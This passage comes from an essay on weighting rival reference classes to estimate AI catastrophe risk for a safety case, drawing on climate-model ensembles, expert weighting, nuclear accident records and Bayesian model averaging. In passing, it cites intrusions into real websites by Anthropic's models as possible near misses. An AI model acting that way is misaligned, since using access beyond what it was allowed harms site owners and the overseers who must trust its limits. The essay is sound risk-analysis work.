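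The two-model formula gives a rough idea of how long a record has to be. Suppose an economist estimates weights for two forecasters from their past errors, and one's mean squared error is 50% larger than the other's. The estimated weights do better than equal ones, on average, after about 23 past forecasts. If the difference is only 20%, it takes about 120. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors, and more forecasters would mean more weights to estimate. Weights are worth estimating when the differences in skill are large or the record is long. For AI catastrophe, the differences between classes may well be large, but there is no record to estimate them from.

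### Cooke's weights for experts

Performance weights have done better in studies of expert judgment, thanks to a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. The analyst asks each expert the questions of interest and roughly ten or more calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. One score measures statistical accuracy, which is low if, for example, half the true answers fall outside the expert's ranges. Another measures information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very low accuracy get no weight.

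Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions with weighting them equally, using 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. Because that comparison favors performance weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and judged them on the rest. Performance weights still won in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 26 about once in 1,500 tries.

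However, the winning score combines accuracy and information. On questions held back from the weighting, the performance-weighted answers had about double the information of the equally weighted ones but only three quarters of the statistical accuracy, which means their ranges were narrower and somewhat less reliable. This may be a good trade for someone planning a budget, but it is a worse one for a safety case, where the main danger is that the truth lies outside the range on the bad side.

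Cooke's method also depends on calibration questions that resemble the real one, and there aren't enough past AI catastrophes to supply them. A developer could still use the method on the people who judge how relevant each class is. For instance, it could ask them to estimate the accident rates of technologies they haven't studied, then give more weight to the judgments of those who did well.

### A record for something that has never happened

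A reference class for AI catastrophe needs some other record, and safety engineers have long used near misses as one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody noticed the open valve in time. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at nearly full power, and about half of its core melted.

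To turn near misses into a rate, an engineer takes what had already failed in each event and uses an event tree to estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The estimated accident rate is the sum of those probabilities divided by the operating time:

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Suppose there were three near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, with a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming accidents. The estimated accident rate would be about 1 in 9,000 per reactor-year, even though no accident has occurred.

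The three intrusions into real websites by Anthropic's models might count as near misses for AI. But using them would require estimating how likely each one was to end in a catastrophe, and no event tree exists to support such an estimate. Counting near misses can also reward poor monitoring, because a developer that records fewer of them gets a lower risk estimate.

Small harms from AI are easier to count than large ones, so an analyst could check which reference class best predicts the number of small harms and give that class more weight when estimating large ones. This works only if small and large harms have similar causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. That rate mostly reflected falls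 and similar accidents, which have little to do with explosions.

A good record has the same limit in climate science. In a test with simulated observations, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2022) found that weighting models by how well they reproduced past temperatures improved predictions of temperature but not of rain and snow.

A third possibility is to adapt the perfect-model test to technologies whose accident rates are now known. The analyst uses only what people knew when a technology was new and checks which reference class would have predicted its later record. In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. A range safety officer had used earlier rockets as the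 reference class. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. The shuttles went on to make 135 flights, two of which ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about 1 in 68. The failure rate of earlier rockets was too high by a factor of less than three, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

This is encouraging for reference classes, but it is a single famous case. An analyst who picks technologies because of their disasters will favor classes with high disaster rates, so the list also has to include technologies that did not cause disasters.

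The comparison with climate models is also imperfect here. A climate model gives different results for different conditions, whereas "earlier rockets" gives 1 in 25 whichever technology the analyst holds out for testing. Testing that class on elevators would show only that elevators are safer than rockets. An analyst can instead test a *rule* for choosing classes, such as "use the closest earlier technology" or "use all inventions that people feared", and then apply the rule with the best record to AI. But people disagree about which earlier technology is closest to AI, so even a rule with an excellent record might not settle which class to use.

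A short list of technologies would also not be enough to set σ_D. In a test on ten held-out technologies, the ranges should contain the true rate for about nine. But a method whose ranges contain the true rate only 70% of the time would still score nine or more in about 15% of such tests.

### Nuclear power as a test case

Nuclear power is useful for comparing these sources because it has detailed engineering models, a study of near misses and a long operating record. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used event trees for two American reactors to estimate the frequency of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

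The world's power reactors have since built up roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate would lead one to expect one meltdown. There have been five large ones: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. How badly this reflects on the model depends on how one counts:

| Record | Count | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
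|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 | about 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Separate accidents, worldwide | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted reactors, United States | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The first row's apparent refutation of the model depends on treating the meltdowns as independent, but a single tsunami caused three of them. Counting accidents instead of reactors makes the evidence much weaker, so even the check on the model depends on the choice of reference class. The American record is compatible with the model, but with only one meltdown it is also compatible with rates from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

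The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the worldwide record rules out, with high confidence, the accident rates in the industry's own analyses. Many of those rates are lower than Rasmussen's, which makes them easier to refute. Defenders of the models can correctly answer that Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design unlike those in the American study, and that many analyses never claimed to cover a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. But the second point is also a criticism, because a modelled rate covers only the accidents the engineers included, and a decision-maker who reads it as the total risk will underestimate the danger.

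*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) used near misses at American plants from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a much higher rate of severe core damage, between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. The nuclear industry objected that this was far too high. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, when even a rate of 1 in 600 would have predicted six or seven. Probably the estimate was too high and the plants also became safer, as operators fixed the weaknesses that Three Mile Island and the near misses had revealed. Compared with the worldwide record of 1 in 4,000, Rasmussen's estimate was about five times too low, and the near-miss estimate was about 7 to 18 times too high.

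AI developers today are closer to where the nuclear industry was just before Three Mile Island. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years without a meltdown. The chance of such a clean record was 98% if the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 67% if it was 1 in 1,000. Skill weights based on meltdowns alone would have given Rasmussen's model only about one and a half times the weight of a class with a rate twenty times higher. Davis-Besse was more useful evidence then, because it showed how a meltdown could start, even though it couldn't establish the rate.

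Rasmussen's team had also identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes, and Three Mile Island involved both. The model was therefore better for identifying how accidents happen than for estimating how often they happen. A developer could reasonably trust a class to show how accidents happen without giving it extra weight when estimating their frequency.

### Skill weights in the four-class example

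Suppose the analysts have tested the rules behind the four classes on a few held-out technologies. The rules behind B and C missed the true accident rates by one order of magnitude on average, and those behind A and D missed by two. With these errors as the distance D in the skill formula, the arithmetic mean depends on σ_D as follows:

| σ_D, in orders of magnitude | Weight on class D | Combined estimate | Compared with the limit of 0.1% |
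|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 2.53% | 25 times above |
| 2 | 16% | 1.6% | 16 times above |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.29% | 2.9 times above |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.10% | at the limit |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.066% | below |

A and D have equally bad records and lose the same amount of weight, but only D's loss changes the estimate. Reducing σ_D from 1 to 0.7 changes the decision from refusal to approval without any new evidence about the system. Knutti and colleagues had dozens of models and still found reasons for both 0.37 and 0.57, which are proportionally further apart than 0.7 and 1. Analysts with a few old technologies could not choose σ_D more precisely than that. A developer who wants approval could pick the lower value and call the result evidence-based.

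Skill weights make sense when three conditions hold together. The record must be long enough to separate skill from luck, the ensemble must be large enough that one wrong weight doesn't decide the answer, and there must be a known reason why success on the tested quantity should carry over to the quantity that matters, as there is for a climate model that has already lost its sea ice. These conditions can be met lower down in a safety case, as with the filter that handles thousands of suspicious requests a day.

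For the probability of a catastrophe, none of them holds at present, and equal weights are the better starting point. A poor record can still count against a class. Watson-Parris and colleagues argue that a single observed value can't reliably rank climate models, so they use the warming since 2014 only to check whether each model is consistent with it. Analysts could likewise reject a reference class's rate if it makes the observed record very improbable, without ranking the remaining rates. In the four-class example no such record exists, so class D keeps its quarter of the weight and the estimate remains 2.5%.

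## How should classes that share data or assumptions be counted?

If someone listed class D twice under different names, it would get two-fifths of the weight instead of a quarter. The arithmetic mean would rise from 2.5% to 4.0%, and the geometric mean of odds from 0.058% to 0.17%, which is over the limit. Listing class A twice would lower them to 2.0% and 0.026%. Someone could in effect count a class twice without knowing it, because two classes with different names can rest on the same accident records or the same argument. This sharing of data, assumptions or methods is called dependence, and it makes the members of an ensemble agree or err together.

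### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose an assessor is four times as likely to approve a safe system as a dangerous one. One approval then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4, and approvals from three assessors who worked separately multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the second and third assessors copied the first one's report, the three approvals together multiply the odds by only 4. Someone who sees three approvals needs to know how the assessors worked to tell which multiplier applies.

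Most real cases are somewhere in between. Statisticians describe them with an effective number, the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the actual ones. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, four estimates are worth 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

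### Family trees of climate models

Climate modelers copy from one another because writing a new atmosphere or ocean component takes enormous effort. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) found that over a quarter of the models it studied used some version of the same atmosphere component. One model had taken its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land from another and added surface waves. This copying pulls the average towards the most-copied models and makes agreement between models less significant. It also makes correlations across models look more certain than they are, because some data points are in effect repeats.

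Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, built a family tree of climate models from their output alone, grouping them by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. Models known to be related were close together, including those from the same institution, those with versions of the same atmosphere component, and successive versions of one model. Two years later, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* reported that most models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors. A new generation therefore adds less information than the same number of independent models would.

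*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traces the ancestry of 167 models through the published literature and identifies 12 main families. It concentrates on atmospheric physics because, as Eos explains, scientists think most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity comes from how models treat clouds and other atmospheric processes. Models in the same family often have similar sensitivities. Weighting by family or by shared code removed part of the rise in sensitivity between the previous generation of models and CMIP6, the generation with the "hot" models, so some of the apparent rise probably came from which families had submitted the most models.

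Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models an ensemble of 24 was equivalent to. They mapped each model's errors for 35 climate quantities, removed the error pattern common to all the models, and measured how similar the remaining maps were. Their effective number is 1 if all the maps are identical and 24 if they are unrelated. They got about 7.5 with one statistical method and 9 with another. A 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, instead of the 4.2% expected from an independent one.

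When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the first method gave only three to four effective models. Some of that error might come from the observations rather than the models, which is a reason to prefer the higher figures. But the models' agreement can mislead mainly because of flaws they all share. The effective number also ranged from about 3 to 15 depending on the climate quantity, so an ensemble doesn't have a single effective number for every question.

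### Splitting the vote between similar models

The weighting formula that Knutti and colleagues applied to Arctic sea ice includes a correction for similar models. In full, the weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

The numerator is the skill term, based on the model's distance from observations. In the denominator, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between model i and another model j, and the sum covers all the other models. The constant σ_S determines how close two models must be to count as similar. A model with no close neighbors has a denominator of about 1 and keeps its full weight. If two models are identical, the distance between them is zero, both denominators are 2, and each model gets half its full weight. Two models σ_S apart each keep 73% of their full weight.

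Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, used the same correction for the US National Climate Assessment. They set the equivalent of σ_S using models whose relationships they already knew, so that a model without relatives would keep a weight close to 1 and n variants of one model would get about 1/n each. With that value, a model with no obvious duplicates kept 0.98, and three variants of a German model got between 0.35 and 0.38 each. Four variants of a NASA model also got about 0.38 each, for a combined weight of about 1.5. A total above 1 seems reasonable because the NASA variants included two structurally different oceans.

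The corrected votes of the 41 models in their table add up to about 28. This is a much smaller reduction than Pennell and Reichler's, from 24 to 9 or fewer, because the correction mostly affects near-copies and ignores weaker resemblances. The correction also partly cancelled the skill weights, since some of the most accurate models had the most relatives. Choosing models on skill alone can therefore select several versions of the same model. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which this could produce a worse average than picking models at random.

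Knutti and colleagues write that adding an identical model doesn't change the result, but this is exactly true only if the other models are far away. Suppose two equally skillful models have a similarity of 0.5 (the value of the exponential term), so each gets half the weight. If someone adds an exact copy of the first, the pair gets 62% of the weight, because the copy also counts as a neighbor of the second model and lowers its weight. Without any correction the pair would get 67%, so the formula removes less than a third of the distortion. Analysts should merge exact copies before applying it.

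### How copies mislead the perfect-model test

Copies also distort the perfect-model test. If the ensemble contains a near-copy of the model treated as the truth, the copy matches that model's simulated past and future. Giving almost all the weight to the closest match then looks excellent in the test, but the real climate has no near-copy among the models.

This is why σ_D rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when Knutti and colleagues kept only one model per institution. They still used 0.37, warning that 0.57 might be too cautious because it makes the method allow for models with extreme behavior. The larger value is better for a safety case because it gives wider ranges, and a range that is too narrow can leave out a disastrous outcome.

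Sanderson and colleagues dealt with the copies more directly. In each round of the test, they removed every model that was closer to the pretend truth than the best model is to the real climate. Weighting the remaining models by skill still reduced the error of the average projection by 9% to 10% at the best setting, so copies don't explain all of the benefit.

The same problem would affect the test on past technologies from the previous section. If the list includes two similar jet airliners, the accident rate of one will closely predict the other's. The rule "use the closest earlier technology" would then get a high score, even though no earlier technology is that similar to AI.

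### Scoring the ensemble as a whole

In *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson tried to handle copies without measuring similarity. They compared weighting each model separately by its errors with choosing the set of weights that makes the combined prediction best match the observations.

For the comparison, they constructed two artificial models of surface temperature. The first was perfect in the Eastern Hemisphere and had random errors in the Western, and the second had the same errors with the hemispheres reversed, so each should have received half the weight. They then added copies of the second model. When they scored each model separately, every member of the ensemble got the same weight, so once there were ten copies, the first model's weight had fallen from 50% to 9% and the copies had 91%. When they scored the ensemble as a whole, the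 first model kept half the weight and the copies shared the other half. They found the same pattern with random errors over the whole globe and with two real climate models.

The second method works because the combined prediction depends only on the total weight of the copies. Giving one copy 30% and another 20% produces the same map as giving one of them 50%, so an extra copy can't improve the fit. Grusdt and colleagues conclude that the method therefore needs no separate correction for dependence.

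For temperature maps, they may be right. But the method starts with equal expected weights for all members, so ten copies start with 91% of the total. Only observations can bring that down to half, and a map provides observations from all over the world. A reference class provides one rate, and nobody knows the true rate for the new system. Even if we learned it was 1 in 1,000, that wouldn't determine the weights, because putting all the weight on C would fit, and so would putting 1% on D and the rest on A.

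Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about ten data points for each model. By that rule, four reference classes would need about forty known accident rates, and each class would have to predict all of them. A class with a fixed rate makes the same prediction every time and can't be fitted this way, so analysts who work with base rates have to judge dependence directly.

### When A and B share a vote

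Suppose classes A and B in the four-class example rest on the same accident records, and their rates differ only because the analysts used different definitions of a catastrophe. Treating them as copies gives each a sixth of the weight and leaves a third each for C and D. The arithmetic mean is then

(0.00001 + 0.0001) / 6 + (0.001 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.0337

or 3.4%, up from 2.5%. The pooled odds become

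1 to (99,999 × 9,999)^(1/6) × (999 × 9)^(1/3) = 1 to 658

or a probability of 0.15%, up from 0.058%. Under the logarithmic pool, the system passed when A and B had two votes and fails when they have one. The effect depends on which classes share a vote:

| Classes sharing one vote | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 0.058% |
| A and B | 3.37% | 0.15% |
| B and C | 3.35% | 0.071% |
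| C and D | 1.69% | 0.022% |

The arithmetic mean is above the limit in every row. It can't fall below about 1.7%, because D has at least a sixth of the weight under any grouping of the four classes. A developer who uses the logarithmic pool has to get the grouping right, because even partial dependence between A and B can change whether the system passes. The pooled estimate reaches 0.1% when the similarity between A and B is 0.47. If the distance between them equals σ_S, their similarity is 0.37 and the system just passes, at 0.091%.

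### Auditing the classes

Climate scientists measure the similarity of their models from output because output is plentiful and the code is hard to inspect. Sanderson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that tracing shared components properly would be "a monumental undertaking", since models have millions of lines of code and many groups don't publish theirs. Overlap between reference classes is easier to trace, because the data and reasoning behind a class often fit on a few pages.

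They also have too little output for the climate scientists' method. If the analysts measured distance between the four base rates in orders of magnitude, with σ_S set to one, D's share of the weight would rise from 25% to 33% only because its rate is far from the others. The calculation would also miss any records shared by two classes with very different rates.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, argue that scientists need a clear statistical definition of independence before they can judge whether models have it. In probability theory, two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. For reference classes, the useful question is whether discovering that class A's rate was badly wrong would be a reason to doubt class B's. An auditor can ask this about each pair of classes, looking in turn at their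 data, causal assumptions and authors.

To measure shared data, the auditor lists the past cases in each class and counts the overlap. If classes of 100 and 80 cases have 60 in common, then 60 of the 120 different cases are shared. The auditor could use that fraction, 0.5, as the similarity in the formula. For A and B, this would be just enough to put the logarithmic pool over the limit. Freitas-Groff's estimates of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% from the extinction of large animals overlap completely, because they are three interpretations of the same fossils, so together they should get the weight of one class. Expert forecasts can also have a hidden overlap with a class. Some of the forecasters who were most concerned about AI reasoned from the fate of less intelligent species, so adding their forecast to an ensemble that already has the species class counts the same extinctions twice.

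Two classes can also have separate records but depend on the same causal assumption. The extinction of the mammoths and the fall of the Aztec empire share no data, but using either to predict the effects of AI assumes that a more capable newcomer tends to displace those already there. If that assumption is false for AI, neither class supports the prediction. Because their records are different, the two classes together should get more than one vote, but because they share an assumption, they should get less than two. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a study by the climate scientist Julien Boé, who found that sharing even one component made the results of two climate models measurably closer. They add that sharing something well established, such as the equations of fluid flow, shouldn't count as dependence. The auditor should likewise ignore shared assumptions that nobody seriously doubts.

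Reference classes from the same author deserve a closer look, because one person may have decided which cases to include, what counts as a catastrophe and how to treat a record with no failures. For climate models, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend one model per institution as a general-purpose rule. They would also drop near-copies from different institutions and keep models from the same institution that differ substantially. Giving each author one vote would be too crude for reference classes. All the classes in Freitas-Groff's comparison come from a single essay, but the classes for fossils and car recalls have little else in common.

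The similarities will still depend partly on judgment, so the auditor should set them before seeing the combined estimate and publish the value for each pair. It also helps to test the scale on obvious cases, as Sanderson and colleagues did with known variants. For example, two readings of the same records should get about half a vote each, and a class with unrelated records and reasoning should keep nearly a full vote.

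No audit can correct for a bias that affects every class equally, because changing the weights won't remove it. If all four classes were equally similar to one another, the formula would divide every weight by the same number and the average wouldn't change. Such a bias may well exist, since every reference class comes from a history that humans survived and so couldn't contain a human extinction. The analysts can respond by reporting a wider range of uncertainty.

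### Estimates that agree because they are right

Penalizing similarity can also reduce the weight of estimates that are close together because they are all close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that two independent models that both approach reality also approach each other. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of two models that lie close together on either side of the observations. Judged only by the distance between them, the models look like copies, but they may be independent and the best available. This will happen more often if models keep improving, and Abramowitz and colleagues say it's unclear how to deal with it.

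Knutti and colleagues reply that their models are still much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other, and that their results hardly depend on how strongly they penalize similarity. This is a good answer for Arctic sea ice today, but it wouldn't hold for an ensemble of very accurate models.

A better reply for reference classes is to make them share a vote when they share sources, whether or not their answers agree. If two classes with unrelated records and different reasoning both give a rate of 1 in 10,000, each keeps its full vote, and their agreement is real evidence. A and B share a vote because they rest on the same records, even though their rates differ by a factor of ten.

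A and B might use the same records because those are the best ones available, and cutting their combined weight from a half to a third could then undervalue good evidence. Under the linear pool, a class's weight is the probability that it gives the right rate for the new system, so the analysts should first decide how likely the shared records are to be the right guide, and then divide that probability between the two ways of reading them. If the records are very good, they may deserve half the weight or more. The analysts would have to justify that share by the quality of the records, since finding a second way to read them doesn't make them any more relevant to the new system.

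## What does Bayesian model averaging add, and when does it mislead?

If a class's weight is the probability that it gives the right rate for the new system, the weight should change when analysts learn how similar systems have fared. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is the standard way to calculate that change. In the four-class example, a record of 50 earlier releases without a catastrophe can cut the combined estimate from 2.5% to about 0.05%, which is under the safety limit. The lower estimate is less trustworthy if the earlier releases differ from the new system or if none of the four classes gives the right rate.

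### From priors to weights

Analysts often try several models, pick the one that fits best, and predict as if it were certainly right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argued in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999) that this makes predictions overconfident and decisions riskier than they look. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) instead keeps all the models and averages their predictions.

The formula is that of the linear pool for rival base rates, with each probability now depending on the data. If exactly one of the models is right, the probability of a catastrophe X is

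P(X | data) = Σ P(X | Mₖ, data) × P(Mₖ | data)

The last factor is the weight of model Mₖ, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

P(Mₖ | data) = P(data | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / Σ P(data | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

P(Mₖ) is the model's prior, and P(data | Mₖ) is its likelihood, the probability it assigned to the data before anyone saw them. A model gains weight if its likelihood is above the ensemble average.

*A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes one of Hoeting's examples, a trial of 312 patients with chronic liver disease. The most probable model for predicting deaths had only 17% of the total probability, and a model that other statisticians had chosen earlier had 5%, so relying on either would have hidden a lot of uncertainty. The researchers then fitted the models to half of the patients and used them to sort the other half by risk. Of the patients whom Bayesian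 model averaging (BMA) rated high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for a model chosen by a standard search and 72% for the single most probable model. In a response printed with the paper, a commentator noted that these percentages had standard errors of 5 or 6 points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". The models used different selections of the same medical measurements, so averaging them could not change much. When base rates differ by a factor of 10,000, the choice of weights can change the average far more.

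### Fifty clean releases

Suppose the analysts in the four-class example find a record after all. Developers have released 50 earlier AI systems, and none caused a catastrophe. For now, treat every release as fully comparable to the new one and independent of the rest. A class with base rate p then gave this record a probability of (1 − p)⁵⁰. With equal priors, BMA gives:

| Class | Prior | Probability of 50 clean releases | Weight afterwards | Contribution to the estimate |
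|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 99.95% | 33.9% | 0.0003% |
| B | 25% | 99.5% | 33.7% | 0.003% |
| C | 25% | 95.1% | 32.2% | 0.032% |
| D | 25% | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.017% |

Class D's rate implied about five catastrophes in 50 releases, but none occurred, so the class's weight falls from 25% to 0.17%. The combined estimate falls from 2.53% to 0.053%, about 1 in 1,900, and the system passes.

The record hardly distinguishes between the other three classes. It was only 5% more probable under A than under C. For the evidence to favor A over C by a factor of ten, the number of clean releases would have to satisfy

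(0.99999 / 0.999)ⁿ = 10, so n ≈ 2,325

The choice among A, B and C therefore still comes from the analysts' priors, and that choice can decide whether the system passes. If they leave D's prior at 25% and put the other 75% on A alone, the final estimate is 0.018%. If they put the 75% on C alone, it is 0.12%, and the system fails.

Class D still supplies a third of the estimate despite its tiny weight, which makes a common shortcut risky. Sroka and colleagues describe "Occam's window", which drops any model that is far less probable than the best one, for example by a factor of more than 20. After 50 clean releases, D is 194 times less probable than A, and dropping it would lower the estimate to 0.036%. The shortcut makes sense for a statistician with thousands of similar models and limited computing time, but with only four classes it saves no meaningful computing time and removes the dangerous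 class.

### What an earlier release is worth

Earlier AI systems are usually weaker than the one under review, and a weak system can be harmless for reasons that don't carry over to a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that each earlier release counts as a tenth of a comparable case. The 50 releases then count as five, and the probability of a clean record under D is 0.9⁵, or 59%, instead of 0.5%. Class D keeps 16% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.7%, which is 17 times the limit, so the system fails. Assuming instead that each earlier system was a tenth as dangerous as the new one gives nearly the same result.

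The estimate falls below the limit only after 38 fully comparable clean releases. With 50 releases, each must therefore count for at least three quarters of a case, and we can't tell from the record alone whether it does.

Independence matters as much as relevance. Developers often release several versions of one model with the same training methods and safeguards. If the 50 releases belong to ten families of five, and the members of a family are either all safe or all disastrous, the record contains ten independent cases and the estimate is 1.1%.

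The calculation also treats D's base rate as exactly 1 in 10, although a rate from a small class could be well above or below that. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that BMA's weights are sensitive to this kind of assumption about a model's parameters. In their example, a model has a parameter whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. An analyst with no strong view might give it a normal prior with a scale of 10, 100 or 1,000. All three priors are practically flat over the plausible values, but compared with the first, the second divides the model's probability by about 10 and the third by about 100.

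In the four-class example, being less sure of D's rate makes the class harder to rule out. Suppose the analysts keep the average at 1 in 10 but spread the possible rates about as widely as a record of ten cases would justify, using the density 9(1 − p)⁸. The probability of 50 clean releases rises from 0.5% to 9/59, or 15%, because D's true rate might be fairly low. The releases also lower the expected rate within the class from 1 in 10 to 1 in 60. Together, these changes put the combined estimate just over the limit:

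| How the analysts treat the record | Weight on D | Combined estimate | Compared with the limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 full, independent cases | 0.17% | 0.053% | below |
| The same, with D's rate uncertain | 4.9% | 0.12% | slightly above |
| Ten families of five | 10% | 1.1% | 11 times above |
| Each release counts as a tenth | 16% | 1.7% | 17 times above |

A defender of a high-risk class could go further and deny that it predicted any catastrophes so far. For example, the argument from extinct megafauna implies nothing about systems less capable than people, so their clean record was as probable under this class as under any other. If D is such a class, its likelihood is about 1, its weight stays at a quarter and the estimate stays at 2.5%. The analysts should therefore ask each class's proponents what it predicted for the earlier releases before calculating any weights.

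The adjustment can also make a clean record count for more than its length alone would justify. This happens when the record comes from badly protected systems and safeguards have since improved faster than the danger has grown. A developer who argues this needs evidence about the safeguards, because the number of releases doesn't show how much safeguards have improved.

### Nine years of temperatures

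Climate science has a recent application with real data. Jiang and colleagues used BMA to estimate how much the world warms for every 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide. They fitted a straight line to each model's simulated temperatures and emissions, then checked how far the observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024 strayed from it. With nine years of data, their formula makes a model's weight proportional to

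(error variance)^(−9/2)

A model with twice the error variance of another gets about 1/23 of the other's weight. With 18 years of data and the same errors, it would get 1/512.

The 37 models got very unequal weights. The best got 11%, four times an equal share, and seven got close to zero. The weights also depended on which simulation represented each model. Jiang and colleagues picked one run per model at random, and when they used all 51 available runs instead, the top model's weight fell from 11% to 6%. The average warming only rose from 0.58°C to 0.59°C per 1,000 Gt, because many of the models give similar answers. With four classes as far apart as A and D, a change of that size in one weight could change the decision.

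Their 90% range is 0.37–0.79°C per 1,000 Gt. They compare it with an IPCC range of 0.27–0.63°C, which they also call a 90% range. But according to the paper, the IPCC's distribution has a mean of 0.45°C and a standard deviation of 0.18°C, so 0.27–0.63°C is one standard deviation either side of the mean and covers only about 68%. The matching 90% range would be about 0.15–0.75°C. Compared with that range, BMA narrowed the uncertainty by a little over a quarter, because the bottom of the range rose substantially and the top rose only slightly.

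Jiang and colleagues tested the method in two ways and judged it well calibrated. In one test, they used the weights from 2016–2024 to reconstruct temperatures from 1961 to 2014, and the observations mostly fell within the predicted ranges. The weighting did not use the earlier temperatures, but the modelers may already have tuned their models to match them.

The other test was closer to real forecasting. The team set the weights using data up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021, then predicted the remaining years to 2024. The four prediction periods overlap and together contain only six different years. The earliest cutoff also left only three years of data for setting the weights. Neither test shows whether BMA would have predicted better than equal weights, and neither can show much about 2100, for which the method projects 2.67°C of warming, compared with 2.39°C using the IPCC's distribution.

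The short record is the main weakness. Natural fluctuations distorted the skill weights based on 34 years of temperatures, and such fluctuations affect a nine-year record much more.

### When none of the models is right

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) assumes that one model on the list is the true one, which statisticians call the closed setting. In the open setting, nobody has written down the true model, and collecting more data can lead BMA to a confident but wrong answer.

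Yao and colleagues show this with a small simulation. The data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4, but the means of the eight candidate models are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The model with a mean of 3 is closest. If the observations average exactly 3.4, BMA gives that model 148 times the weight of the model with a mean of 4 after 50 observations, and nearly 500 million times the weight after 200. BMA ends up putting almost all the weight on a model with the wrong mean, even though a mixture of the two nearest models would predict better.

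The four classes could fail in the same way. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100, ten times the limit, and a long record shows ten catastrophes in 1,000 comparable releases. That record is far more probable under C than under D, because D's rate implies 100 catastrophes. BMA therefore puts nearly all the weight on C and estimates the rate at 1 in 1,000, so the system just passes, even though the observed rate is ten times the limit.

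Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is "soft model selection". It spreads weight across models only while there is too little data to identify the single right one. Minka was responding to a study in which BMA had done worse than other ways of combining models. The paper's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to a group if it lies inside at least two of them. A majority vote among the circles is always right, but BMA gradually moves all its weight to whichever circle is slightly more accurate on its own, even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%. BMA's accuracy therefore falls as the data grow.

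Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that make the *combination* predict well. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each gives to the missing one. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst picks the weights that maximize

Σ log (w₁p₁ᵢ + w₂p₂ᵢ + … + wₙpₙᵢ)

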